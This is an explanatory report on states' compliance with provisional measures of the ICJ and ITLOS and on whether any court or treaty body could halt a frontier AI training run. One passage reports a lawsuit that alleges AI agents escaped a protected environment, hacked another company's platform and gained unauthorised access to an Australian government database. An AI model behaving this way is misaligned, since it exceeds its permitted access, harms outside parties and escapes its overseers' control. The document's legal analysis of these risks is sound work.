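The tuna order stopped binding Japan when Japan won its challenge to jurisdiction, but a state can also ignore an order that still binds it. International courts have no police to enforce their orders, so they depend on the respondent's willingness to obey and on pressure from other states.

### The duty to comply and how courts supervise it

Article 290(6) of UNCLOS has always made provisional measures binding, but the ICJ did not settle whether its own measures were binding until its 2001 judgment in the LaGrand case. On 3 March 1999, it had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, while it heard Germany's case. Arizona executed him that day. In its judgment, the court reasoned that its power to order measures exists to protect the parties' rights until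 judgment, so the measures must be binding. According to the ICJ's summary, the court found by 13 votes to 2 that the United States had breached the order.

A state can breach an order even if the conduct the order restrains turns out to be lawful. In 2017 the ICJ ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. In 2024 the court decided that Ukraine had not proved that Russia's ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination, but still held that Russia had breached the order by keeping the ban. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) points out that an applicant may therefore win a finding of responsibility without proving its original claim. In a scientific dispute, a respondent could not excuse a breach by later showing that its activity was harmless.

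The legal consequences of a breach are usually mild. In 2015 the ICJ declared that Nicaragua had breached the 2011 order by digging new channels in the disputed wetland. It did not order Nicaragua to pay the costs of the second round of interim proceedings, although four judges thought it should have.

Courts supervise compliance mainly by asking for reports. Rule 95 of the ITLOS Rules requires each party to report as soon as possible on what it has done or plans to do. In the Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire case, ITLOS's special chamber gave both states a month to file a first report and authorised its president to request more information afterwards.

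The ICJ has moved towards closer supervision. Since 2020 it has been able to appoint a committee of three judges to examine the parties' reports and recommend further steps. The court kept recent reports confidential until 12 January 2026, when it published all twelve reports Myanmar had filed about its treatment of the Rohingya, almost 1,600 pages. Under an amended rule in force since 2 February 2026, the court must publish the reports it requests unless a party objects and the court decides to withhold them. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), ITLOS was already posting such reports on its website.

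Publishing a state's reports lets journalists and other governments check its account, but *The ICJ's new rules on provisional measures reports* (2026) warns that publication may also discourage candour or turn the reports into propaganda. The amended rule does not expressly give the other party a right to reply, although the court published The Gambia's comments on Myanmar's reports. Reports are also limited to the information the government has and chooses to share.

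### Why the Security Council rarely helps

Article 94(2) of the UN Charter lets a state that has won an ICJ judgment ask the Security Council to enforce it. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) notes that the Council has never used its power to enforce a judgment. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a proposal to do so. Article 94(2) mentions only a "judgment", so it may not cover provisional measures. The ICJ judge Julia Sebutinde writes that the Council is even less likely to enforce provisional measures than judgments, unless the breach is serious enough to threaten international peace.

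Britain asked the UN Security Council to act in 1951, after Iran rejected the ICJ's interim measures in the Anglo-Iranian Oil case. The Council postponed its debate until the ICJ had ruled on its own jurisdiction, and the court then found that it had none. UNCLOS gives the Council no role in enforcing ITLOS measures.

Garay and colleagues propose a way to enforce ICJ decisions without the Security Council. They argue that every state has a legal interest in compliance with these decisions, because the ban on using force makes a peaceful alternative necessary. Any state could then take countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations towards the state in breach. This would help a small applicant with powerful allies, but it would help much less against a state that others are afraid to confront. Governments could also use it as a pretext for sanctions they already wanted.

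### The record in fishing, drilling and wetland cases

Some orders about natural resources have worked without any enforcement. In the Johor Strait case, the two governments completed the expert study and settled. In the MOX Plant case, the United Kingdom consulted Ireland, though not always promptly.

Côte d'Ivoire argued that Ghana had broken the provisional measures order's ban on new drilling, because Tullow had continued to work on wells it had started before the order. In its 2017 judgment, the special chamber unanimously found no breach. The narrow wording helped Ghana, since a company could finish an existing well without starting a new one. It also gave the chamber a more definite test of compliance than a general order to avoid harming the environment would have.

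Japan's compliance is harder to judge. Japan stopped its 1999 experimental fishing on the date it had promised and appears to have suspended the programme while the order was in force. But the order also capped Japan's total catch, and ITLOS had no independent way to verify that catch.

A 2006 review cast doubt on Japan's reported catches by comparing them with sales in Japanese fish markets. The head of Australia's fisheries agency said publicly that Japan had been taking 12,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year for twenty years. Japan disputed this but admitted exceeding its quota by about 1,800 tonnes in 2005. It accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes a year for 2007 to 2011.

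If the Australian figures were roughly right, Japan exceeded the ITLOS limit in 1999 and 2000 by far more than the experimental catch that had led to the lawsuit. Japan's reports to ITLOS would not have revealed this, and its government may not have known the true catch of every boat. The ordinary catch was harder to monitor than the experiment, which was an official programme with published dates, because it came from many boats scattered across the southern oceans. Since 2010 the commission has required documents that track the fish from the boat to the market, so it can check what the boats report.

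Iceland openly defied an earlier fishing order. In 1972 it extended its exclusive fishing zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles. The ICJ ordered it not to enforce the new limit against British and West German boats, and capped the annual British catch at 170,000 tonnes and the West German catch at 119,000. Iceland denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not appear. Its coastguard cut the nets of British trawlers, and Britain sent warships to protect them. In November 1973 the two governments agreed on a temporary British catch of about 130,000 tonnes, well below the court's cap, so Iceland gained more by defying the order than it would have by complying.

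Nicaragua appears to have complied with the ICJ's 2013 order but not its 2011 order. The 2013 order described a specific task on a site that satellites could photograph. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* reports that Nicaragua also paid Costa Rica the $378,890.59 that the ICJ awarded in 2018 for damage in the area.

### France and the Nuclear Tests cases

In 1973, the ICJ came closest to restraining a major power's strategic technology. France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia since 1966, and fallout had reached Australia and New Zealand. Both countries sued France on 9 May 1973 and asked the court to stop the tests until it decided their cases.

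France replied by letter that the court plainly had no jurisdiction. France had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, except for disputes about national defence. Australia and New Zealand also relied on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France considered defunct. France asked the court to drop the cases and refused to appear.

The scientific dispute was about low doses of radiation. Australia and New Zealand said that any additional exposure could harm their populations, while France said that the fallout was negligible. The ICJ did not decide between them, but said that the evidence, including reports by the UN committee on atomic radiation, did not exclude the possibility that fallout would cause irreparable damage. It used this standard to restrain a nuclear weapons programme. ITLOS later relied on almost the same standard in the Johor Strait case, but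 refused to stop the works.

On 22 June 1973, the court indicated by 8 votes to 6 that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. A parallel order covered New Zealand and its associated Pacific islands. The orders did not prohibit nuclear weapons or underground tests, but France was not yet ready to move its programme underground.

France exploded another bomb in the atmosphere on 21 July, 29 days after the orders. New Zealand had sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board, and Australian trade unions were boycotting French goods. France finished that series of tests in August and carried out another between June and September 1974. It objected to the ICJ's jurisdiction, and it could also deny that it was breaking any legal obligation because lawyers still disagreed about whether the court's provisional measures were binding.

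On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers repeated the commitment over the following months. On 20 December the court decided, by 9 votes to 6, that these public statements legally bound France to end atmospheric testing. It concluded that Australia and New Zealand had therefore obtained what they wanted and that nothing was left to decide. It did not rule on its jurisdiction or on whether the tests had been lawful. Four dissenting judges objected that the applicants had also asked for a ruling on legality, which a promise about the future did not provide.

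France kept its promise and never tested in the atmosphere again, but this is hard to attribute to the court's orders. In its June announcement, France explained the change by the stage its nuclear programme had reached. The lawsuits and protests probably made it politically harder to continue, and they may have encouraged France to make its commitment public. Even so, France completed two more series of tests and stopped when it had another way to develop its weapons. Like the British and Singaporean undertakings, France's commitment largely followed existing plans.

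New Zealand returned to the court in August 1995, after President Jacques Chirac announced that France would end a three-year pause in testing and carry out up to eight underground tests. France had withdrawn its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in January 1974, so New Zealand could not bring a new case. It relied instead on a sentence in the 1974 judgment that let it return if the basis of that judgment were affected. New Zealand argued that underground tests could also contaminate the sea and that France should first assess their environmental effects.

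On 22 September 1995 the International Court of Justice rejected New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3. The court's 1974 judgment concerned atmospheric tests, so underground tests did not affect the basis of that judgment. France had already carried out the first test on 5 September. It ended the series after six tests, in January 1996, and signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in September 1996.

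### Russia and the ships it seized

In September 2013, activists from the Arctic Sunrise, a Dutch-flagged ship operated by Greenpeace, tried to climb a Gazprom oil platform in the Arctic. Russia seized the ship and detained the 30 people on board. The Netherlands began arbitration and asked ITLOS to order their release. Russia said it had not accepted UNCLOS procedures for disputes about its law enforcement and did not take part in the proceedings.

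On 22 November 2013 ITLOS ordered Russia, by 19 votes to 2, to release the Arctic Sunrise and the people detained from it once the Netherlands posted a bond, and to let both leave the country. The Netherlands posted the bond within days. Russian courts had already started granting bail, but the foreign detainees could leave only in late December, after the Russian parliament passed an amnesty. The ship did not leave Murmansk until 1 August 2014.

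In August 2015 the arbitrators ruled that Russia had unlawfully seized the ship and had breached the ITLOS order. They later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. In 2019 the two governments settled for €2.7 million, which Russia paid, so a state can't always avoid the financial consequences by refusing to take part in the proceedings. The amnesty and the approaching Winter Olympics in Sochi may also explain the release, so the order may have added pressure without being decisive.

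Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels and 24 servicemen near the Kerch Strait in November 2018. It argued that UNCLOS procedures did not apply because the incident involved military activities, which it had excluded by declaration. It sent ITLOS its views in writing but did not attend the hearing. On 25 May 2019, by 19 votes to 1, ITLOS ordered the immediate release of the vessels and the men. The men went home in a prisoner exchange on 7 September. Russia returned the vessels on 18 November, three weeks before a summit with Ukraine in Paris.

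The order required immediate release, but Russia took several months, so it failed to comply with the order as written. Ukraine did get back everyone and everything the order covered. Late compliance still has considerable value in disputes about detention, but much less when the order is meant to prevent an irreversible act, such as an execution or the release of fallout.

### What the compliance studies found

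The most common estimate is that states have complied with about half of the ICJ's provisional measures. Garay and colleagues report that Matei Alexianu, a legal researcher, gave that figure in 2023 and said the rate was falling as the court took on more controversial cases. Völkerrechtsblog gives a similar figure for cases since 2001, and so does *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, though repetition does not make the estimate more certain. In a 2004 study, Constanze Schulte also found poor compliance with provisional measures, but largely good compliance with final judgments.

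A compliance rate depends on what counts as compliance. A researcher could classify the Arctic Sunrise order as defied, partly obeyed or eventually obeyed, depending on the date of the assessment. The samples are also small. By Garay and colleagues' count, the ICJ granted measures only ten times in its first fifty years, so reclassifying one order from that period would change the period's compliance rate by ten percentage points. The court granted measures eight times between August 2023 and July 2024.

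Vosloo's *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (2024) includes a dataset of orders from 1947 to 2023, which other researchers can use to test different definitions of compliance. Saengkrai and Yüksel's dataset covers individual measures that states requested up to the end of 2024, and records what the court granted but not whether states complied. They found that since the LaGrand judgment the court has granted fewer requests in full and more in part. If courts increasingly choose milder measures, the compliance rate could stay stable even as states become less willing to accept strict ones.

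The contrast with final judgments also depends on the period. Webb classified 20 judgments from about the past decade, five of which imposed no obligation. In the 13 cases where she assessed performance, states complied fully in five (38%), partially in four and not at all in four, so they complied at least partially in 69%. Webb considers the long-term record much better, partly because states often carry out judgments after years of delay, which would defeat the purpose of provisional measures.

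Völkerrechtsblog reports that states have filed compliance reports in every case where the ICJ required them. But in 2022 the court did not require regular reports from Russia about the war in Ukraine, and Gapsa (2022) suggests it may have expected Russia not to comply. The complete filing record therefore partly reflects which states the court asked. ITLOS has prescribed measures in only about a dozen cases, too few for a meaningful compliance rate.

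### Recent defiance of the ICJ

Garay and colleagues conclude that Myanmar, Russia and Israel have largely ignored the ICJ's orders in cases under the Genocide Convention. When the court ordered Russia in March 2022 to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, the Kremlin's spokesman said it could not take the decision into account because Russia had not consented. In May 2024 the court ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, but Mizzima reported that the offensive continued.

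Smaller states have also resisted such orders. In February 2023 the court ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement along the road connecting Armenia with Nagorno-Karabakh, where about 120,000 ethnic Armenians lived. Baghdassarian (2023), in *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan*, found that the blockade of the road was unchanged 43 days later. That September Azerbaijan took the region by force, and nearly all of the ethnic Armenians fled.

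Venezuela rejected a May 2025 order not to hold elections in territory that Guyana administers. Magliveras (2025) regards Venezuela's December 2023 referendum on the territory as an apparent breach of an earlier order, and notes that the court did not raise the matter itself when Guyana failed to complain. The referendum is a less clear example, because the earlier order prohibited changes to the situation in the territory but did not expressly ban the vote.

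Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, argues that even when a state does not comply, an order can give third countries a reason to apply pressure and help the parties judge their prospects. He thought pressure was more likely to work on Israel than on Russia, because Israel relies on Western allies and cares about its reputation. He noted that shortly before the hearings, Israel's attorney general had warned against calls to harm civilians. Israel's later defiance over Rafah suggests that concern for reputation may influence what officials say more easily than it stops a military operation.

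### Why states comply or refuse

The table compares nine orders. Its third column is a rough judgment, since governments rarely reveal what an order costs them.

| Order | Did the respondent take part? | Main cost of complying | What the respondent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland's fishing limits, 1972 | No | Less control over its main industry | Enforced the limits |
| French nuclear tests, 1973 | No | Delay to its weapons programme | Carried out two more series |
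| Japan's tuna catch, 1999 | Yes | Extra catch worth tens of millions of dollars | Suspended the experiment; total catch uncertain |
| MOX plant, 2001 | Yes | Time and some disclosure | Consulted, not always promptly |
| Singapore's reclamation, 2003 | Yes | Part of an S$8 million study | Carried out the study |
| Nicaragua in the wetland, 2011 | Yes | Giving up activity in a small disputed area | Dug two new channels |
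| Arctic Sunrise, 2013 | No | Giving up control over the detainees and ship | Released them late |
| Ghana's drilling, 2015 | Yes | Slower expansion of an oil field | Complied |
| Ukrainian naval vessels, 2019 | In writing only | Giving up a bargaining advantage | Released them late |

How much each state had to give up explains much of this pattern. France and Iceland both refused to give up something they considered vital. The United Kingdom and Singapore could comply without stopping their projects. Ghana accepted a real restriction, but the chamber had let it continue the most valuable work. Nicaragua is the clearest exception, because it defied an order that would have caused it little material loss. Its territorial claim may have mattered more to the government than the land's economic value.

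Modest measures tend to cost less money, but they can still be politically difficult. Delaying an execution, for example, costs a state little. The ICJ asked the United States only to postpone LaGrand's execution, and Arizona refused. When the court asked Pakistan in 2017 not to execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a military court had convicted of spying, Pakistan complied. One difference is that Arizona, not the federal government, controlled LaGrand's execution. A national government may not directly control everyone whose conduct its treaties restrict.

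Good relations between states seem to make compliance more likely, especially when the order requires continuing cooperation, as in the Johor Strait case. But they do not guarantee it. Iceland and Britain were NATO allies when their ships confronted each other, and France was not an enemy of Australia or New Zealand. Friendly governments may also comply because their disputes tend to involve smaller stakes, so the effect of friendship is hard to separate from the effect of the stakes.

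Great powers can better withstand retaliation, and permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves. France, Russia and the United States, which all defied orders, fit this explanation. But the United Kingdom, also a permanent member, carried out most of what the MOX order required, while Iceland, Myanmar and Azerbaijan defied orders without having a veto. Power probably matters most when compliance is costly, because a powerful state can keep refusing when a weaker one might have to give in.

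A state's failure to participate in proceedings is a useful warning sign that it may not comply. The legal scholar Colter Paulson found that willingness to appear before the ICJ was directly related to compliance with its final judgments, as Webb reports. The same seems true of the environmental and resource orders in the table. But appearing may reflect a government's willingness to comply rather than cause it, and Myanmar, Israel and Azerbaijan all defended themselves before the ICJ, then largely disregarded its orders.

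## Which body could order a state to stop training an AI model

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. It needs thousands of specialised chips, and most companies that can carry one out are in the United States or China. Other governments may fear that the finished model will help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or that its developer will lose control of it.

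AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) have already caused trouble across a border. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026), which opened a lawsuit in California, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hacked another company's platform. It also lists an incident in which an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

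If Australia wanted the ICJ to halt OpenAI's next training run, it would have to sue the United States for allowing the run, because only states can be parties to ICJ cases. It would need American consent to the court's jurisdiction and would have to identify a legal duty that the United States owes to Australia.

### Consent from the United States, China and the United Kingdom

The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states that accept the court's jurisdiction in advance. Australia is one of them, but the United States and China are not, so Australia cannot use its declaration to bring a case against either. The United States ended its acceptance in the 1980s, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there.

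Either country could still consent to a single case, though a government that expects an order against it has little reason to. If a state sues without any other basis for jurisdiction, the ICJ's rules prevent the court from taking any step, including ordering provisional measures, until the respondent agrees.

| State | Accepts ICJ jurisdiction in advance? | Position under UNCLOS | What an applicant could do |
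|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Not a party | Ask for its consent, or find another treaty that sends the dispute to a court |
| China | No | Party, but has opted out for military activities, sea boundaries and some other disputes | Sue only over harm connected with the sea |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with exceptions | Party, but has opted out for military activities and some other disputes | Sue at the ICJ after six months' notice, unless an exception applies |

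The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could block a case about AI even though it looks like the easiest of the three to sue. Its declaration, which the ICJ publishes as *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes disputes with any current or former member of the Commonwealth, such as Australia, Canada, India and Ireland. Other states must give written notice of the dispute at least six months before they sue. The United Kingdom can change the declaration at any time, with immediate effect, so it could respond to the notice by excluding all disputes about AI before the six months are up.

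The British government has already narrowed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in response to a lawsuit. In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Six of them, including the United States and China, had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so those cases never began. The court dismissed the case against the United Kingdom in October 2016 for lack of jurisdiction. In February 2017 the government announced that it was adding two of its main arguments from that case to its declaration accepting jurisdiction, and excluding disputes about nuclear weapons, according to BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons*.

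France and the United States reacted similarly to lawsuits over military matters, and a government that regards AI as vital to its security would probably do the same.

A state could bring a case against China under UNCLOS, but the claim would have to concern the sea. An island state might argue that the power stations supplying a Chinese data centre emit greenhouse gases, which ITLOS treated as marine pollution in 2024. A tribunal could then order an assessment or restrict the emissions. But provisional measures must protect the rights at stake in the main case, and those rights would not concern what the data centre was computing. The developer could therefore switch to cleaner electricity and continue the same training run.

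The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, does not itself give any court the power to order a state to stop training a model. It largely excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, and it requires governments in a dispute to negotiate or choose another peaceful way to settle it.

### The duty to prevent harm in other countries

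If a tribunal had jurisdiction, the most likely claim would be that the respondent had breached its duty to prevent transboundary harm. In the 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, the ICJ said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state does not breach it merely because an accident happens.

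In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on states' duty to prevent harm to other countries from hazardous activities. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often consult them. Under the articles, states must try to prevent disastrous harm even when its probability is low, and many AI researchers describe the danger from advanced models that way. The articles also call for states to assess a hazardous activity before it begins and to consult the countries it might affect.

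However, the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Poisonous gas drifting over a border clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the articles cover harm from an AI agent that runs on servers in one country and copies files in another. The argument for covering it would be stronger if the agent shut down a power grid.

No international court has applied the duty to AI training, but the argument might follow legal work on cyber operations. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of international lawyers set out how they think existing law applies to such operations. In their view, a state must take care that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for other states. Governments disagree about whether this is binding law. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough to establish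 it as a customary rule for cyberspace.

Australia could cite the database incident as evidence that American regulation had failed to prevent unauthorised access to its systems, which would help it show a plausible right. It would still have to connect the incident to a model that did not yet exist, and the United States could answer, as Uruguay did, that building something is different from operating it.

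### Why an advisory opinion cannot stop a training run

The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on what international law requires of states that host AI developers, and no state could prevent this by withholding consent. But Article 41 lets the court protect the rights of the parties until it decides their case, and advisory proceedings have no parties whose rights the court could protect. The opinion would also not be binding.

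An advisory opinion would also take too long. The General Assembly requested the climate opinion in March 2023, and the court delivered it in July 2025. An opinion that the duty to prevent transboundary harm covers AI development could still help a later applicant show a plausible right, but the court would need the respondent state's consent to hear the case.

### The Security Council's power to demand a halt

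The UN Security Council can order a state to stop an activity without that state's consent to the particular case. Under Article 40 of the UN Charter, the Council may call for "provisional measures" to keep a dangerous situation from getting worse.

In July 2006 the Council invoked this article to demand that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, including research and development. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was to verify the suspension. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The demand is a closer precedent for halting AI training than any of the court orders on fishing or construction, because the Council was worried about what Iran might eventually do with the technology.

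The United States and China can each veto such a demand, so the Security Council could realistically use this power only against a country that had started a dangerous project without the protection of any permanent member.

### Suing the companies in a national court

A national court can order a company to stop training an AI model without any government's consent to its jurisdiction. On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits argue under California's Unfair Competition Law that the companies' practices endanger public health, safety and property.

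The nonprofits want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day they sued, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want it to stop AI systems from conducting or directing such research autonomously. The limit on capability would freeze an existing level, as the catch limits in the tuna order did, but a quota in tonnes is much easier to apply.

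To sue under this law, the plaintiffs must show that they themselves have lost money or property. They say they have diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). No court had ruled and no defendant had responded by 13 November (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

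Florida's case against OpenAI is closer to a request for provisional measures, because the state wants to restrain the company before the final judgment. Florida sued in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The parties spent part of the first months disputing jurisdiction, until a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In its motion, the state argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

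OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. An international tribunal might have recorded this promise as an undertaking. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, seeking, among other things, an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

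Both lawsuits use the companies' own warnings as evidence. The California complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements could serve the same purpose as the parties' agreement in the tuna case that the stock had declined. They would carry less weight in an international court because the respondent would be the American government, which is not bound by what a company's executives say.

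Foreign governments can generally sue in American courts, so Australia might have a better chance against OpenAI in California than against the United States in The Hague. But an injunction there would not bind Chinese developers, and the companies it did bind would argue that it only helped their foreign rivals.

### MIRI's two draft agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to create a new body by treaty. Its researchers think artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a technical staff, a director-general and a 15-member Executive Council.

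Article IV of the draft sets limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation:

- States must prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- They must report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before they start, and the agency may refuse or monitor them.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. It can do this without a complaint from another state or proof of irreparable prejudice.

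The pause power would seldom apply to a frontier training run, because the draft bans those. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the draft's limit. The council could make exceptions to the ban by a two-thirds vote, and a pause order would matter most for runs allowed under these exceptions.

Under Article III, the director-general can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it. The council has 24 hours to look for consensus and then decides by majority vote. An Article IV pause has no such time limit, although it could be just as costly to the developer. The draft lets states appeal against excessive delays in approving a run but provides no similar appeal against a pause.

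Disputes between states follow Article XI, which does not involve a court. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining state can go to the council, which may require more monitoring, make the accused state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

The main weakness of this procedure is that Article XI does not provide for interim orders. If one state accuses another of a secret training run and the accused state denies it, the article does not require the accused state to stop while the council investigates. Yet Article XII allows any party with credible evidence of a prohibited project to take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort. A binding order to switch off the suspected data centre for a few weeks would be a much safer intermediate step.

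In November 2025, MIRI published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> thresholds but replaces the large council with one that initially has only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve changes.

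The council decides by consensus, so neither member could be bound by an order it opposed. Majority voting would not change this, because a majority of two members is both of them. The council could act against a third country, but if China suspected an American company of breaking the limits, the council could not order a halt without American agreement. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's ability to check the other's compliance independently. The threat that the other side will resume its own training might deter cheating better than an order would.

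In the earlier draft, the five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto. If only the minimum of ten members attended, six votes could extend an emergency threshold even if the United States or China objected, which would make both countries unlikely to join.

### Other proposals for a pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty less restrictive than either MIRI draft. Developers could train models above a computing threshold if they passed audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The power to pause would again belong to technical bodies.

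*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would create an international AI tribunal alongside a regulatory commission. The tribunal's judges could settle disputes about the proposed treaty without depending on a vote of the governments involved.

### Whether a court or an agency should decide

An agency's clearest advantage over a court is that it would have monitored the training from the beginning. Under MIRI's first draft, the agency's staff could inspect the training code and obtain checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Judges and any experts they appointed would need time to understand the system.

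The difference in speed between a court and an agency with standing authority is smaller than it looks. ITLOS usually takes about a month to issue an order, but the ICJ acted within a day of Germany's request in the LaGrand case. More of the delay comes before a case is filed, for instance during the six-month notice period that the United Kingdom requires, and an agency with standing authority avoids that delay.

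The main argument for a court is its independence. MIRI's first draft would give one agency the power to set thresholds, monitor compliance and order pauses, under a council of governments that might be running rival AI projects. A government could vote to pause a competitor's training run for commercial reasons and claim to be acting out of caution. ICJ judges serve nine-year terms and do not take instructions from governments. Judges can still show national loyalty. The only dissenter from each Pulp Mills refusal was the judge appointed by the losing state, but one vote could not change the result.

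A court's legitimacy is harder to compare with a council's. A court hears both sides, publishes its reasons and lets a small state bring a case against a large one. But deciding how much risk the world should accept from AI is partly a political choice, and governments on a council can be held accountable for that choice in a way that judges cannot.

The law of the sea already combines a regulator that can suspend an activity with a court that can review the regulator's conduct. Under UNCLOS, the council of the International Seabed Authority can issue emergency orders suspending seabed mining to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The authority's exploration rules let its secretary-general impose temporary measures for up to 90 days while the council considers the matter. The Seabed Disputes Chamber can review how the authority treats a company, as it did in NORI's case.

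An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by letting technical staff pause a training run at once and giving the developer's government a quick appeal to a tribunal. UNCLOS forbids the chamber to substitute its own discretion for the authority's. Under a similar rule, judges would check whether the agency had acted fairly and within its powers, and leave the agency's staff to assess the model. The pause would also have to take effect without the council's approval, because otherwise the United States or China could still block it under the two-member version.

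## How provisional measures against a training run would work

Suppose that governments adopt an AI treaty whose tribunal can order provisional measures on the same terms as Article 290 of UNCLOS, either to protect a party's rights or to prevent serious harm. The treaty, the case and the five draft orders below are hypothetical, but the facts about OpenAI and other named companies are real. No international tribunal has heard a request about AI training, so the predictions about how judges would rule are inferred from the fishing, construction and drilling cases.

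### Hypothetical: State A asks for a halt in State B

Under the treaty, a state must not allow a training run if credible evidence suggests that the finished model could carry out serious cyberattacks without human direction, unless independent experts have approved the safeguards. The parties also agree each year on a cap on the computation that any single run may use. Last year's cap was 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Talks on a new cap failed, and State B says that none now applies.

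Suppose a company in State B begins a 90-day training run that will use 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at a steady rate. On day 10, State A starts proceedings and asks B to halt the run until judgment. A's government laboratory has tested the company's previous model, which anyone can buy, and the model broke into six of ten well-defended test networks. The company replies that an early checkpoint (a saved copy) of the new model broke into only one. A's scientists answer that an early checkpoint is bound to be weaker than the finished model, and that the company may not have given it the best tools. Only the company has the checkpoint, so nobody else can verify its test.

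Evidence of this kind can change quickly. OpenAI at first thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety framework. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the tuna case, the parties would have waited years for better evidence, but judges in an AI case could reasonably ask for more tests before making a costly order.

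### Applying the five tests

State A can rely on the treaty for jurisdiction. State B might answer that the training run concerns its national security, but that argument would defeat the request only if the treaty has a security exception.

A claims a right to have B prevent forbidden runs. That right is plausible if the judges ask only whether it exists. If they also want evidence of a breach, as the ICJ did in Ukraine v. Russia in 2017, A could offer its laboratory's results, though those results concern the older model. A can easily show the link between the right and the measure, because a halt would keep the company from finishing the model that A says the treaty forbids.

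Urgency is harder to show. The run will end long before judgment, but Argentina could have said the same about Uruguay's construction of the pulp mills, and the ICJ still found no imminent harm at that stage. B would argue that a model on the company's own servers harms nobody until the company releases it.

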